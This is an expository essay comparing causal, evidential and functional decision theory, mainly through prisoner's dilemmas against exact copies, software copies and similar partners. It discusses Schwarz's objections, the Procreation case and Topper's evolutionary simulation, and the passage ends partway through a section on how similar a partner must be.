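# Cooperation with copies and predictors of oneself in functional decision theory, and the value of being modelled accurately

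## How causal, evidential and functional decision theory weigh a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) have divided the field for decades. Under CDT, an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under EDT, she should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the world. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival to both. Its standard statement is *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An FDT agent regards herself as running a decision procedure and asks which output of that procedure would be best. She counts everything that depends on the output, including the behaviour of anyone else who runs the same procedure and of anyone who has predicted what it will produce.

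The three theories recommend the same option in most everyday choices. When someone chooses between soup and salad, for example, the only thing connected with her choice is the lunch it brings about. In general, the theories agree whenever an agent's act causes everything that correlates with it. They disagree when the world contains copies of the agent or people who model her accurately, and the simplest example is a two-player game.

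### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose, separately and without communicating, whether to cooperate or to defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs, in dollars:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 1,000,000 for each | nothing for her, 1,001,000 for the other |
| She defects | 1,001,000 for her, nothing for the other | 1,000 for each |

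The dollars stand for utility, or how much a player values an outcome overall. They already include any concern she has for the other player, so appealing to kindness does not resolve the puzzle. The game is played only once, so neither player can reward or punish the other in a later round.

Defecting dominates cooperating in this game. One act dominates another if switching to it, with everything else held fixed, sometimes helps and never hurts. Here, switching to defection always helps. A defector gets 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000 if the other player cooperates, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other player defects.

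The same reasoning applied to both players gives the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only her own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player would gain 1,000 by defecting. So two players who both avoid the dominated act get 1,000 each, while two who cooperate get a million each.

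Both definitions assume that the other player's choice stays the same when a player changes her mind. This assumption is harmless when the other player is a stranger with her own way of thinking, but the decision theories disagree about whether to make it when the other player is a copy.

A player who does not know what the other will do usually compares acts by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities an act might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose she assigns a probability of one half to the other player cooperating, whichever act she is considering. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 500,000 and defecting 501,000, and defecting stays 1,000 higher whatever probability she starts from. Now suppose she expects the other player to do whatever she does. If she lets the probability depend on the act she is considering, cooperating can have a much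 higher expected utility. The three theories disagree about whether she may do this.

### One formula, three readings

CDT, EDT and FDT are all theories of expected utility. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation, slightly simplified, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that it occurs in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does *a*. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory differ only in how they interpret the hooked arrow. In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will maximise a sum of this kind, but his theorem does not specify how to interpret the arrow.

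Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write out the three readings as sums over the possible states *s* of the world, with u(a, s) for the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. For EDT the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities:

EDT: Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given that the agent does *a*. She treats her own act as evidence about the world.

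The smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms introduced in 1980, illustrates an objection to EDT. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes cancer in 99 per cent of those who have it. Smoking itself does not cause cancer, and 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the disease. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth a million. If the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, then conditioning on the act gives refraining a value of 990,000 and smoking a value of 11,000, so the EDT agent refrains. But refraining does not lower her risk of cancer, because it does not change whether she has the lesion. David Lewis complained that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news".

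Defenders of EDT respond with Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an agent with the lesion can feel her craving, and that once she has noticed it, she learns nothing more about her health by lighting the cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that defenders of EDT have a fair complaint here and advise philosophers to drop the example. They offer others, including a choice between taking 1 dollar and taking 100. With some tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and anyone hit by a ray must pay 1,000 dollars for a check-up. An EDT agent who is almost sure that she will take the 1 dollar has to regard taking the 100 as a sign that a ray has struck her, so she takes the 1 dollar, as she expected. She has no craving to notice in this case, but a defender of EDT may reasonably ask how she came to be almost sure that she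 would make the worse choice.

CDT replaces the conditional probability with an intervention:

CDT: Σ P(s | do(ACT = a)) · u(a, s)

The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It takes two inputs. One is a probability distribution P over the variables that matter; the other is a graph G, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. In the smoking lesion problem, arrows run from the lesion to the act and from the lesion to the cancer, and both the act and the cancer have arrows to the agent's payoff. To evaluate smoking, she then works through the graph:

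1. She sets the variable ACT to "smoke" by fiat and deletes the arrow that leads into it. In this scenario the lesion no longer has any say in whether she smokes.
2. She follows the arrows that lead out of ACT and recalculates every variable she reaches, using the new value. Here that is only her payoff.
3. She leaves every other variable at its old probability. The lesion and the cancer are not downstream of ACT, so their probabilities do not move.
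4. She works out the expected utility of the resulting scenario, then starts again with ACT set to "refrain".

Her chance of cancer is the same in both scenarios, so smoking has the higher expected utility by 1,000. Conditioning would have treated the act as evidence about the lesion, and so about the cancer, but deleting the arrow from the lesion to the act prevents this.

FDT keeps the operator and applies it to a different node:

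FDT: Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

The node FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the agent's decision function when it runs on her beliefs P and her graph G. Levinstein and Soares summarize the change as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent's physical action is now only one of the things that may depend on this output. If another player runs the same function, a second arrow leads from the node to that player's action, and setting the node to "cooperate" produces a scenario in which both players cooperate.

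In the smoking lesion problem, the FDT agent smokes, as the CDT agent does, because no arrow leads from the decision function to the cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's full calculation, the lesion changes what the agent wants, so she cannot tell which of two decision functions she is running. Smoking then comes out ahead by 1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion, because the function under consideration controls what she does only if she has it.

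A function can use a model that includes its own output without circularity, because the agent needs only a variable that stands for the output and does not need to know its value in advance. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. A CDT agent who observes *x* conditions on it, discarding every scenario in which she would have seen something else. An FDT agent who observes *x* instead changes the node on which she intervenes. She asks what would follow if her function returned *a* on input *x*, and her comparison still includes scenarios in which she never receives that input. This matters a great deal when her observation depends on somebody's prediction of how she would respond to it, though not when the observation has nothing to do with her.

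Causal, evidential and functional decision theory differ on what would have followed from acts an agent did not perform. Nobody ever observes those consequences, so no experiment could show which theory is correct about them. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) explains that an agent who performs an act and watches the result will find her prediction for that act confirmed under any of the theories.

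### Subjunctive dependence

An agent using FDT has to know which variables receive an arrow from her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion is subjunctive dependence, which they say holds between a function and the behaviour of any two physical systems that both compute it. Their example is two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be nearly sure that the other will show it too, because both compute the same sum, even though no signal passes between them and their circuits may be quite different. The small remaining doubt is that something like a cosmic ray might have disturbed one of the machines.

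Functional decision theory distinguishes subjunctive dependence from causal dependence and from mere correlation. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. What she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the output had been different. The theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Now suppose the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink, because the colours don't depend on anything the two calculators share.

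A common cause in the history of two calculators cannot fully explain why we expect them to give the same answer to the same problem. Yudkowsky argued this in 2010 using calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer knows the complete physical state of each. She has not done the multiplication herself, but she has heard that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she thinks each equally likely. If the calculators were linked only by their common history, her knowledge of their present state would make the two displays independent for her, and she would give a probability of one quarter to both showing 669186. She actually gives it one half, because she is certain that the displays will match. A graph whose nodes are all physical events therefore misrepresents her beliefs, so Yudkowsky adds a node for the result of the computation, with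 an arrow to each display.

He takes the arrows to describe uncertainty about a calculation, which happens to behave much like uncertainty about a cause. He warns against treating the extra node as a non-physical object that affects the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares are similarly agnostic about the metaphysics.

The claim that defecting dominates cooperating relies on imagining that one player's act changes while the other's stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if both players run the same function, this is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. Each method of constructing hypothetical scenarios has its own notion of dominance. An agent following either FDT or CDT never takes an act that is dominated in that theory's sense, so the fact that defecting dominates in the CDT sense is not an independent argument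 for CDT.

This seems right, but a causal decision theorist can accept everything about the calculators too. She expects the displays to match, and if she plays against a copy of herself, she expects the copy to do what she does. She denies only that this expectation should guide her choice when her act has no influence on the other player. The calculators show that there is a reliable correlation of a distinctive kind, but it takes a separate argument to show that a rational agent should treat that correlation the way she treats the effects of her acts.

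### A map that the agent must already have

An agent can use the FDT formula only if it has the graph G, which must show what depends on the outputs of mathematical functions as well as what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the world as it would be if the sentence were true, but they do not know how to define one, so they use Pearl's *do* and assume the graph is given. Pearl has worked out how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. There is no accepted method for inferring subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

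One difficulty for FDT is that a deterministic function has only one output on a given input, so an agent who considers any other output is supposing something logically impossible, a counterpossible. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs some measure of how similar two algorithms are, because a predictor may run only a decent approximation of the agent, and a partner may reason in nearly the same way. They acknowledge that no full theory of counterpossibles or algorithmic similarity existed when they wrote, and they confine themselves to cases in which the dependences seem obvious.

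That is a sensible way to begin, but it limits what the formula can settle. Two people can both accept FDT, face the same partner, and choose differently because one has drawn an arrow that the other left out. There is little room for this disagreement when the partner is an exact copy, but a great deal when it is a human opponent who has read the same books.

### From superrationality to functional decision theory

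In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used "superrationality" to name the view that rational players in a symmetric game should choose as if all will choose alike. Superrational players cooperate, because they do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The view applies only to symmetric games among rational players, so it does not cover a partner who resembles the agent only in part, or a predictor who is not playing the same game. Later theories replace the symmetry of the game with a more general condition, that two systems share a computation.

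Much of their development took place on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. He had been alluding there to an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT). According to the online *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted an alternative on 13 August 2009, explaining that he saw little hope of TDT appearing soon. His proposal was later called "updateless decision theory" (UDT).

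Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a program S that has access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. If it returns Y, every program that calls S on X will receive Y, and so will every program that calls a logically equivalent routine on X. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. If S is unsure which universe it inhabits, it considers several candidate programs. S should return the output whose consequences across all these programs it values most.

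Dai's program, S, does not adjust its probabilities when the input X arrives, because it does not need to. If S never receives X in some universe, and nothing there depends on what S would do with X, that universe runs the same way whatever S returns, so it does not affect the comparison between outputs. Dai checks this with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program that maximizes its forecasting score will estimate the chance of red at each draw as the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is the answer that ordinary updating gives. Dai does not specify how S should form beliefs about mathematical facts that it cannot prove, and assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that does so.

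Six days later, Yudkowsky summarized TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as the rule that an agent should choose as though she controlled the logical output of the abstract computation she implements. The long version, from 2010, adds nodes for the results of computations to Pearl's causal diagrams, as in the Neptune example, and makes the agent's own decision one of those nodes. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. He also argues that a CDT or EDT agent who could rewrite herself would, on a large class of problems, choose to imitate a TDT agent.

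TDT and UDT differ in what the agent chooses. A TDT agent takes her present knowledge as given and picks an act. Dai's original UDT program did not update, but it too picked an output only for the input it received. In February 2010 he published a correction, which said that the agent should pick a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the corrected procedure. Before it receives any input, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and selects the best one, *f\**. When an input X arrives, it returns *f\**(X).

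A small example shows why the correction matters. Suppose two copies of an agent are in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each can see her room number and must press button A or button B, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. An agent who sees the number 1 and deliberates only about what to do on seeing it cannot settle on a button, because the merit of A depends on what her procedure returns on seeing a 2, which is also undecided. An agent who chooses a policy can adopt "A in room 1, B in room 2". The policy "B in room 1, A in room 2" would work equally well, so the copies also need to break ties the same way, which they do because they are copies.

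In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) then looked for a decision procedure suitable for AI systems whose interests align with human ones. They singled out two insights as worth building on, the choice of policies and reasoning about logical counterfactuals. FDT combines both. Like TDT, it uses a graph with a node for the agent's own computation, and like UDT, it does not condition on what the agent has observed. The published formula maximises over acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version that maximises over policies, and that the choice makes a difference only in certain dilemmas with several agents. Games among copies involve several agents, so the choice can matter there.

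Philosophers gave the theory a mixed reception. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a journal that rejected it, and he published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thinks the theory is driven by the intuition that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it. He does not share this intuition, because he holds that in some situations people who choose irrationally end up richer than people who choose well.

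Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader could pay only the followers of EDT. Their claim is about what they call fair problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent does in the dilemma and not on the theory that led her to do it. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. In their May 2020 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares rely less on success as a measure and more on cases where they think almost everyone will agree about the right choice.

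### Being modelled and modelling others

If other people's models of an agent can affect what she gets, those models have value to her, and so do her models of them. It is easy to confuse the value of being modelled with the value of modelling others.

An agent can give something up so that others can predict her choices more accurately. Suppose somebody will do her a favour worth B if he predicts that she will return it, and his predictions are right with probability *q*. An agent who would return the favour receives it with probability *q*, and one who would not return it receives it with probability 1 − *q*. If his accuracy rises from *q* to *q′*, the agent who would return the favour gains (*q′* − *q*) × B on average, ignoring what she gives up to return it. The agent who would not return it loses the same amount.

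Whether accurate prediction helps or harms an agent therefore depends on what she will do later, and the theories disagree about that. Before the prediction, a CDT agent can see that a reputation for returning favours would help her. She can also see that once she has received the favour she will have no reason to return it, so she has cause to fear a benefactor who can predict her accurately. An FDT agent who would return the favour has cause to seek him out. Other predictors want to know who will give in to a threat, and an agent benefits from being predictable to them only if she would refuse.

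Modelling other players provides information about what they will do. The usual rule is that information is worth getting only if some possible result would change one's choice. By that rule, a CDT agent in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no use for a forecast of the other player, because she will defect whatever the forecast is. An FDT agent may have a use for one if she does not know whether the other player reasons as she does. She would cooperate with a near-copy and defect against somebody who defects regardless, and she might learn from the forecast which of them she is facing. If she already knows that she is playing an exact copy, she does not need a forecast.

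An agent can want to be modelled accurately without wanting to model others accurately, or the reverse. A reliable cooperator whose partner's habits are common knowledge may gain a lot from being recognised as reliable and nothing from investigating the partner. A swindler would like to understand everyone else without being understood himself.

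## The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

The simplest case for functional decision theory is a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact copy. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with it. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Both know they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The payoffs are in the previous section's table. Mutual cooperation earns each of them 1,000,000 dollars, and mutual defection earns each 1,000. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor, which is covered in its own section below.

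### Three ways to reason about the twin

A CDT agent assigns the same probability to her twin cooperating whichever act she is considering, because nothing she does can affect her twin's choice. She therefore expects to get 1,000 more by defecting. If she thinks harder about that probability, she will notice that her twin is reasoning the same way, and she will set it close to zero. This gives her no reason to reconsider, since defecting still gets her 1,000 more. Both of them defect and get 1,000 each.

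An EDT agent judges each choice by what she would expect if she learned that she had made it. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would be certain that her twin had too, so she values cooperating at 1,000,000 and defecting at 1,000. She needs no view about why the two choices match. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent who is already certain that she will defect does so, because cooperating then has probability zero and she cannot condition on it. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that many philosophers think conditional probabilities can be defined even when the condition has probability zero.

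An FDT agent observes that she and her twin are following the same course of reasoning, and asks what it should conclude. She gets 1,000,000 if it leads both of them to cooperate and 1,000 if it leads both to defect, so she cooperates.

EDT and FDT assign the same two values to the options here, but for different reasons, and some small changes to the case make them recommend different acts. Suppose the players are strangers with unrelated ways of thinking, and in records of past games, players with the same blood type chose alike nine times in ten. An EDT agent who takes the records at face value gives cooperating an expected utility of 900,000 and defecting 101,000, so she cooperates with a stranger of her own blood type. An FDT agent defects unless she thinks a shared way of deciding explains the pattern. A defender of EDT can again use the tickle defence and say that once the agent knows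 her own reasons, her act gives her no further evidence about the stranger.

The theories also disagree if the twins move in turn and the second learns what the first did. Suppose the first has cooperated. An EDT agent moving second compares 1,001,000 with 1,000,000 and defects. The first player can foresee this, since she would do the same in that position, so she defects and they get 1,000 each. An FDT agent moving second reasons that the first player worked out this response before choosing, and would cooperate, giving both 1,000,000, if the response was to cooperate, but defect if it was to defect. The second player therefore cooperates, even though she already knows what the first has done.

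### Copies in software

No two people reason in exactly the same way, so software makes a clearer example. Suppose a deterministic program values money for itself but not for its copies. An engineer copies it and moves the copy too far away for any signal to pass between them before both have chosen. Both receive identical inputs. Each can either send the other 1,000,000 dollars or take 1,000 for itself, which produces the payoffs above.

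Unless the hardware fails, the two programs cannot choose differently. If someone offered the first program ten million dollars to do anything its copy will not do, it would fail however elaborate its attempt, because the copy would be making the same attempt. So one program cannot cooperate while the other defects. The program will get 1,000,000 if it cooperates and 1,000 if it defects.

CDT gives this program strange figures. Suppose the program starts out 99 per cent sure that its copy will defect. It then values defecting at 11,000 and cooperating at 10,000. It knows that it will receive 1,000,000 if it cooperates, but it chooses using the figure of 10,000. A causal decision theorist can reply that the figures measure what the act would cause, not what the program should expect to receive, and the act does not cause the copy's choice. This reply is consistent, but it means that the program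 should set aside the most reliable thing it knows about its situation, that its copy will make the same choice.

The program and its inputs already fix what both the first program and its copy will do. One might object that this leaves the first program nothing to influence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any principled objection to an agent "controlling" the output of her decision function applies equally to a deterministic CDT agent controlling her own physical act. Both agents imagine alternatives to something that could not have gone otherwise, and choose by comparing them. This answers the charge that FDT involves magic, but a causal decision theorist can still hold that only an act's effects should count.

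CDT still recommends defecting if the program does not know which of the two copies it is. Whichever copy it is, its act has no effect on the other's act, and it cares only about its own money. This kind of uncertainty can matter when a predictor works by running a simulation, because the agent might be the simulation, in which case its act might cause the prediction.

A single computation determines what both machines do, and neither machine acts on the other. To cooperate, the players therefore need to share only the procedure that decides their moves, though exact copies of a whole mind would match in everything else too. Two people can use the same short calculation to work out that hunting together brings in more food than hunting alone, and still differ in other ways, such as what they like to draw. An exact copy guarantees that the procedure matches, and the next section covers how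 much less similarity is enough.

### Do FDT agents end up richer?

An FDT agent who plays against her copy gets 1,000,000, while a CDT agent gets 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares base most of their case on results like this. They say that supporters of all three theories would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT. They think it would be odd if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children adopted the correct theory and did worse.

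Causal decision theorists usually answer that the CDT agent had worse options. She could get only 1,000 or nothing because her copy defected, while the FDT agent could get 1,001,000 or 1,000,000 because her copy cooperated. The CDT agent took the larger sum available to her, and the FDT agent took the smaller. This answer has some force in puzzles where a third party gives better options to agents of one kind. Here, though, only the copy's choice determines the agent's options, and the copy follows the same theory she does, so the CDT agent's options are worse because CDT recommends defecting.

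Suppose she learns tonight that someone will copy her tomorrow and that she will then play against the copy. She would pay up to 999,000 for a device that forces both to cooperate, because it would raise her payoff from 1,000 to 1,000,000. After the copying, she would pay up to 1,000 to free only herself from the device. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a theory that leads to this reversal does not recommend its own use. They report that Simon Burgess and James Joyce, both causal decision theorists, accept the inconsistency and regard it as rational.

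Schwarz replies that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. One method holds the situation fixed, including the other player's choice, and compares what each act would earn. By this measure the defector always does better, by 1,000. Another also counts the situations that an agent's dispositions lead her into, as an engineer would when building an agent to score the most over its lifetime. Schwarz grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better by the second measure. He thinks the first is closer to the right test of a decision theory, though he says he cannot prove it. His post called the recommendation to cooperate with a twin "insane". He later withdrew the word for this case, but he still thinks the rational choice is to defect.

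Against an exact copy, the first method is misleading because it compares payoffs that nobody receives. No CDT agent collects 1,001,000 in that case, and no FDT agent leaves with nothing. A reader made a similar objection in a January 2019 comment on Schwarz's post, arguing that nearly all the situations in which FDT does worse are impossible if everyone's behaviour is certain. Schwarz replied that he meant cases with some chance of error. But even if one copy in a hundred malfunctions and does the opposite of what it should, FDT agents average 990,000 here and CDT agents 11,000.

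Still, Schwarz is right that neither measure is neutral. The first varies the agent's choice while holding the copy's fixed, which is how a CDT agent already reasons, and the second favors FDT. So the argument from wealth cannot persuade a consistent causal decision theorist. It does make her position uncomfortable, because she has to wish she had a different way of choosing, even though the game's payoffs depend only on what the two players do.

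Schwarz also argues that the ranking depends on the environment. In a case called Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what people would do in Newcomb's problem, where agents who leave 1,000 dollars behind tend to find a million in another box. The demon puts a million in the box only for people who would take the 1,000. FDT agents would leave it behind, so they do worse. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude cases like this as unfair, because the demon rewards people for how they would act in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call it unfair. The complaint doesn't apply to the twin dilemma, because each player's payoff depends on what the players do in that game.

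### The Procreation case

Schwarz has another example, Procreation, in which FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents. A woman is deciding whether to have children, and she is sure that having them would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there would be a significant chance that she did not exist, and she would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children.

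Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 10, and never existing 0, and she thinks it 95 per cent likely that her father ran the same function on the same problem. If he didn't, she would have been born whatever she chooses. As an FDT agent, she values refraining at 5, which is a 5 per cent chance of 100, and having children at 10, so she has children. A CDT agent in her place takes her existence as settled and values refraining at 100, so she refrains and has a happy life.

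Two readers argued in the comments that the case is incoherent. If the father faced the same choice, his existence must have depended on his own father's decision, and so on back. An ancestor whose existence did not depend on the decision would have refrained, ending the family line. Schwarz answered that he had claimed only that the woman has reason to believe her father faced the same choice. Both CDT and EDT can handle that belief without paradox, and he asked for a proper application of FDT that does the same. I think he is right, because an agent can be fairly confident of something false, and a decision theory should still recommend an action in that case.

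Another reader gave a better answer in January 2022, which is that the two agents face different problems. The CDT agent is choosing between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent is choosing between a bad life and no life. Causal decision theorists say much the same about the twin dilemma, where an FDT agent's copy cooperates and a CDT agent's copy defects. But in the twin dilemma the other player always shares the agent's theory, whereas in Procreation the father follows FDT even when his daughter follows CDT, so she benefits from a decision that her own theory would have opposed. If the father instead follows the same theory as his daughter, CDT fathers refrain and hardly any CDT daughters are born, so FDT does better by the daughter's own values.

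This removes the claim that FDT loses a fair comparison, but it doesn't answer a further point Schwarz makes. An FDT agent considers what would follow if FDT *in general* recommended an act, including what would have happened before she was made, and not only the consequences of her own dispositions. An engineer who programs both players in the twin dilemma should make them cooperate. But an engineer who builds one agent today cannot change what its predecessors did, so if he expects it to face the original Procreation case, he should not build it to follow FDT. FDT agents therefore do not always do what their designer would want, even though people often recommend the theory from the designer's point of view.

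### A CDT agent who cares about her copy

Schwarz points out that CDT agents will also cooperate with their twins if each player cares enough about the other. He thinks an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent for a world like ours should build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others.

With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the agent needs to care only slightly about her copy for cooperation to be the better choice. Suppose she values each dollar that goes to her copy at *w* times a dollar of her own. If the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 1,000,000 + 1,000,000*w* to her, and defecting 1,001,000. If the copy defects, cooperating is worth 1,001,000*w*, and defecting 1,000 + 1,000*w*. In both cases cooperating is better when *w* is above one thousandth. Schwarz's own version uses prison sentences of one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and ten for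 a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses and goes free. He says that silence becomes dominant if the prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. It does, but only weakly, because when the twin confesses, the two of them serve ten years in total whatever the prisoner does.

The obvious objection is that this changes the game, because the payoffs were supposed to include any such concern already. Schwarz agrees, and says that changing the game is the point of the proposal. He is responding to the worry that evolution should have favoured agents who make the supposedly irrational choice, and he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* for a fuller account. A reader complained in October 2022 that the proposal removes the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for comparing decision theories. That complaint seems fair,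 though limited. The proposal explains how cooperative creatures might arise, but leaves open what a selfish agent should do when she meets her copy.

Caring agents also behave differently from FDT agents outside the twin dilemma. A CDT agent that cares about everyone, with *w* above one thousandth, will cooperate with a stranger who is certain to defect and will receive nothing, whereas an FDT agent will defect.

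CDT can cause trouble for copies even when they already want the same thing. In November 2022 a reader described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that decide by majority vote. Schwarz changed the example to three pilots who reach their conclusions from the same data. If all is well, they should fly on to their destination. If they disagree, one of them has probably malfunctioned, and they should land at the nearest airport. Each pilot knows that her vote matters only if the other two disagree, and in that case she would want to divert. So under CDT all three vote to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination. Schwarz wrote that intuitively they should vote to go on, that EDT gives this answer but CDT seems not to, and that he found this perplexing at first glance. Making the pilots care more about one another would not help, because their interests already coincide. The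 reader thought FDT might do even worse than CDT, because an FDT autopilot would judge its commands partly by an imagined past that conflicts with its instruments, but nobody in the exchange worked out whether it would.

### Topper's simulation

Part of this dispute is about which agents would prosper in a population, which a simulation can address directly. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated 10,000 agents playing repeated rounds of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector received 10 and the other player 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected, standing in for CDT agents, and a third followed FDT.

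Before choosing, each agent received a signal about the other's type that was right 90 per cent of the time. An FDT agent combined the signal with the share of each type in the population, and assumed that any other FDT agent who received the same signal would choose as it did. With these settings, it cooperated when the signal said "FDT" and defected otherwise. In each generation, the agents played 100 rounds with random partners. One per cent of the population then reproduced and one per cent died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. A further 0.1 per cent changed to a random type.

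In the first generation, the expected payoff per game was 6.8 for an FDT agent, 6.1 for a defector and 3.1 for an unconditional cooperator. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and did so again in six runs with random payoffs. This result depended on the accuracy of the signal. At 60 per cent or below, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they defected and spread at the same rate as the defectors. At around 65 per cent, they eventually took over.

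FDT agents also won from a small starting share, but more slowly. According to Topper, they began to cooperate with one another only when they were about as numerous as the defectors. When he turned mutation off, the defectors kept their lead of about nine to one. So random changes of type, not higher earnings, made the FDT agents numerous enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

The simulation shows that agents who cooperate with their own kind can prosper if they can recognise one another. It does not test the reasoning behind FDT, because a simple rule such as "cooperate when the signal identifies the other agent as your type" would have earned just as much with the original settings. Topper also did not include a type that gives off the FDT signal and then defects. Such a mimic would usually have earned 10 against an FDT agent, so his claim that FDT resists invasion holds only for the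 rivals he tried. He also acknowledges that, oddly, agents in a population that entirely follows FDT still defect whenever the signal misidentifies their partner, although they are certain that the partner is another FDT agent.

Topper also had agents guess a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. Each FDT agent assumed that all other FDT agents would guess the same number as her, and solved for the number that would then be two-thirds of the average. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, she guessed 21.05, which was exactly right if the random guesses averaged 50. The CDT agents guessed 23.68 because they ignored other CDT agents when estimating the average. The FDT agents' advantage depends heavily on how Topper programmed the CDT agents, as he partly concedes. A CDT agent can try to predict her copies' guesses even if she believes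 that her own guess doesn't influence them.

### What better modelling would add

An exact copy does whatever the agent does, so she doesn't need a forecast of its choice. She also has no reason to make the copy's model of her more accurate, because their choices already match.

Her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that the other player is a copy. Suppose she gives this a probability of *r*, and otherwise expects a stranger who always defects. An exact copy has the same evidence, so it is equally unsure about her. Under FDT, cooperating has an expected value of 1,000,000*r* and defecting has an expected value of 1,000, so she should cooperate if *r* is above one thousandth. The threshold is the same if the stranger always cooperates.

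With these payoffs, finding out for certain whether the other player is a copy is worth less than 1,000 to her. If *r* is one half, she will cooperate anyway, and the information is worth only 500 on average, by saving her from cooperating with a stranger. If *r* is below one thousandth, the information could bring her an extra 999,000, but it is very unlikely to. The information is worth nothing to a CDT agent. Recognition is worth much more when the loss from cooperating with the wrong player is large compared with the gain from mutual cooperation. In Topper's game the loss and the gain are both 3, and his FDT agents cooperated only when they could distinguish one another from the defectors reasonably well.

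## A partner who reasons alike but is not a copy

Players rarely face an exact copy of themselves. More often, a partner had the same teachers, or runs the same software with different settings, and will probably reach the same conclusion. Whether cooperating with such a partner is the better choice depends on how closely the two choices are connected and on what each player stands to gain or lose.

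### How similar is similar enough?

Let *r* be the chance that the partner makes the same choice as the agent, whether the agent cooperates or defects. (In the previous section, *r* was the chance that the other player was an exact copy.) With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the agent gets 1,000,000 from cooperating if the choices match and nothing if they don't, which is 1,000,000*r* on average. Defecting brings her 1,000 if they match and 1,001,000 if they don't, which is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r* on average. Cooperating is better when *r* is above 0.5005.

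That is barely above one half, but these payoffs strongly favour cooperation because a cooperator gives up only 1,000 to provide the other player with a million. Suppose instead that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Cooperating is now worth *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, and defecting is worth 2(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better only when *r* is above 0.75.

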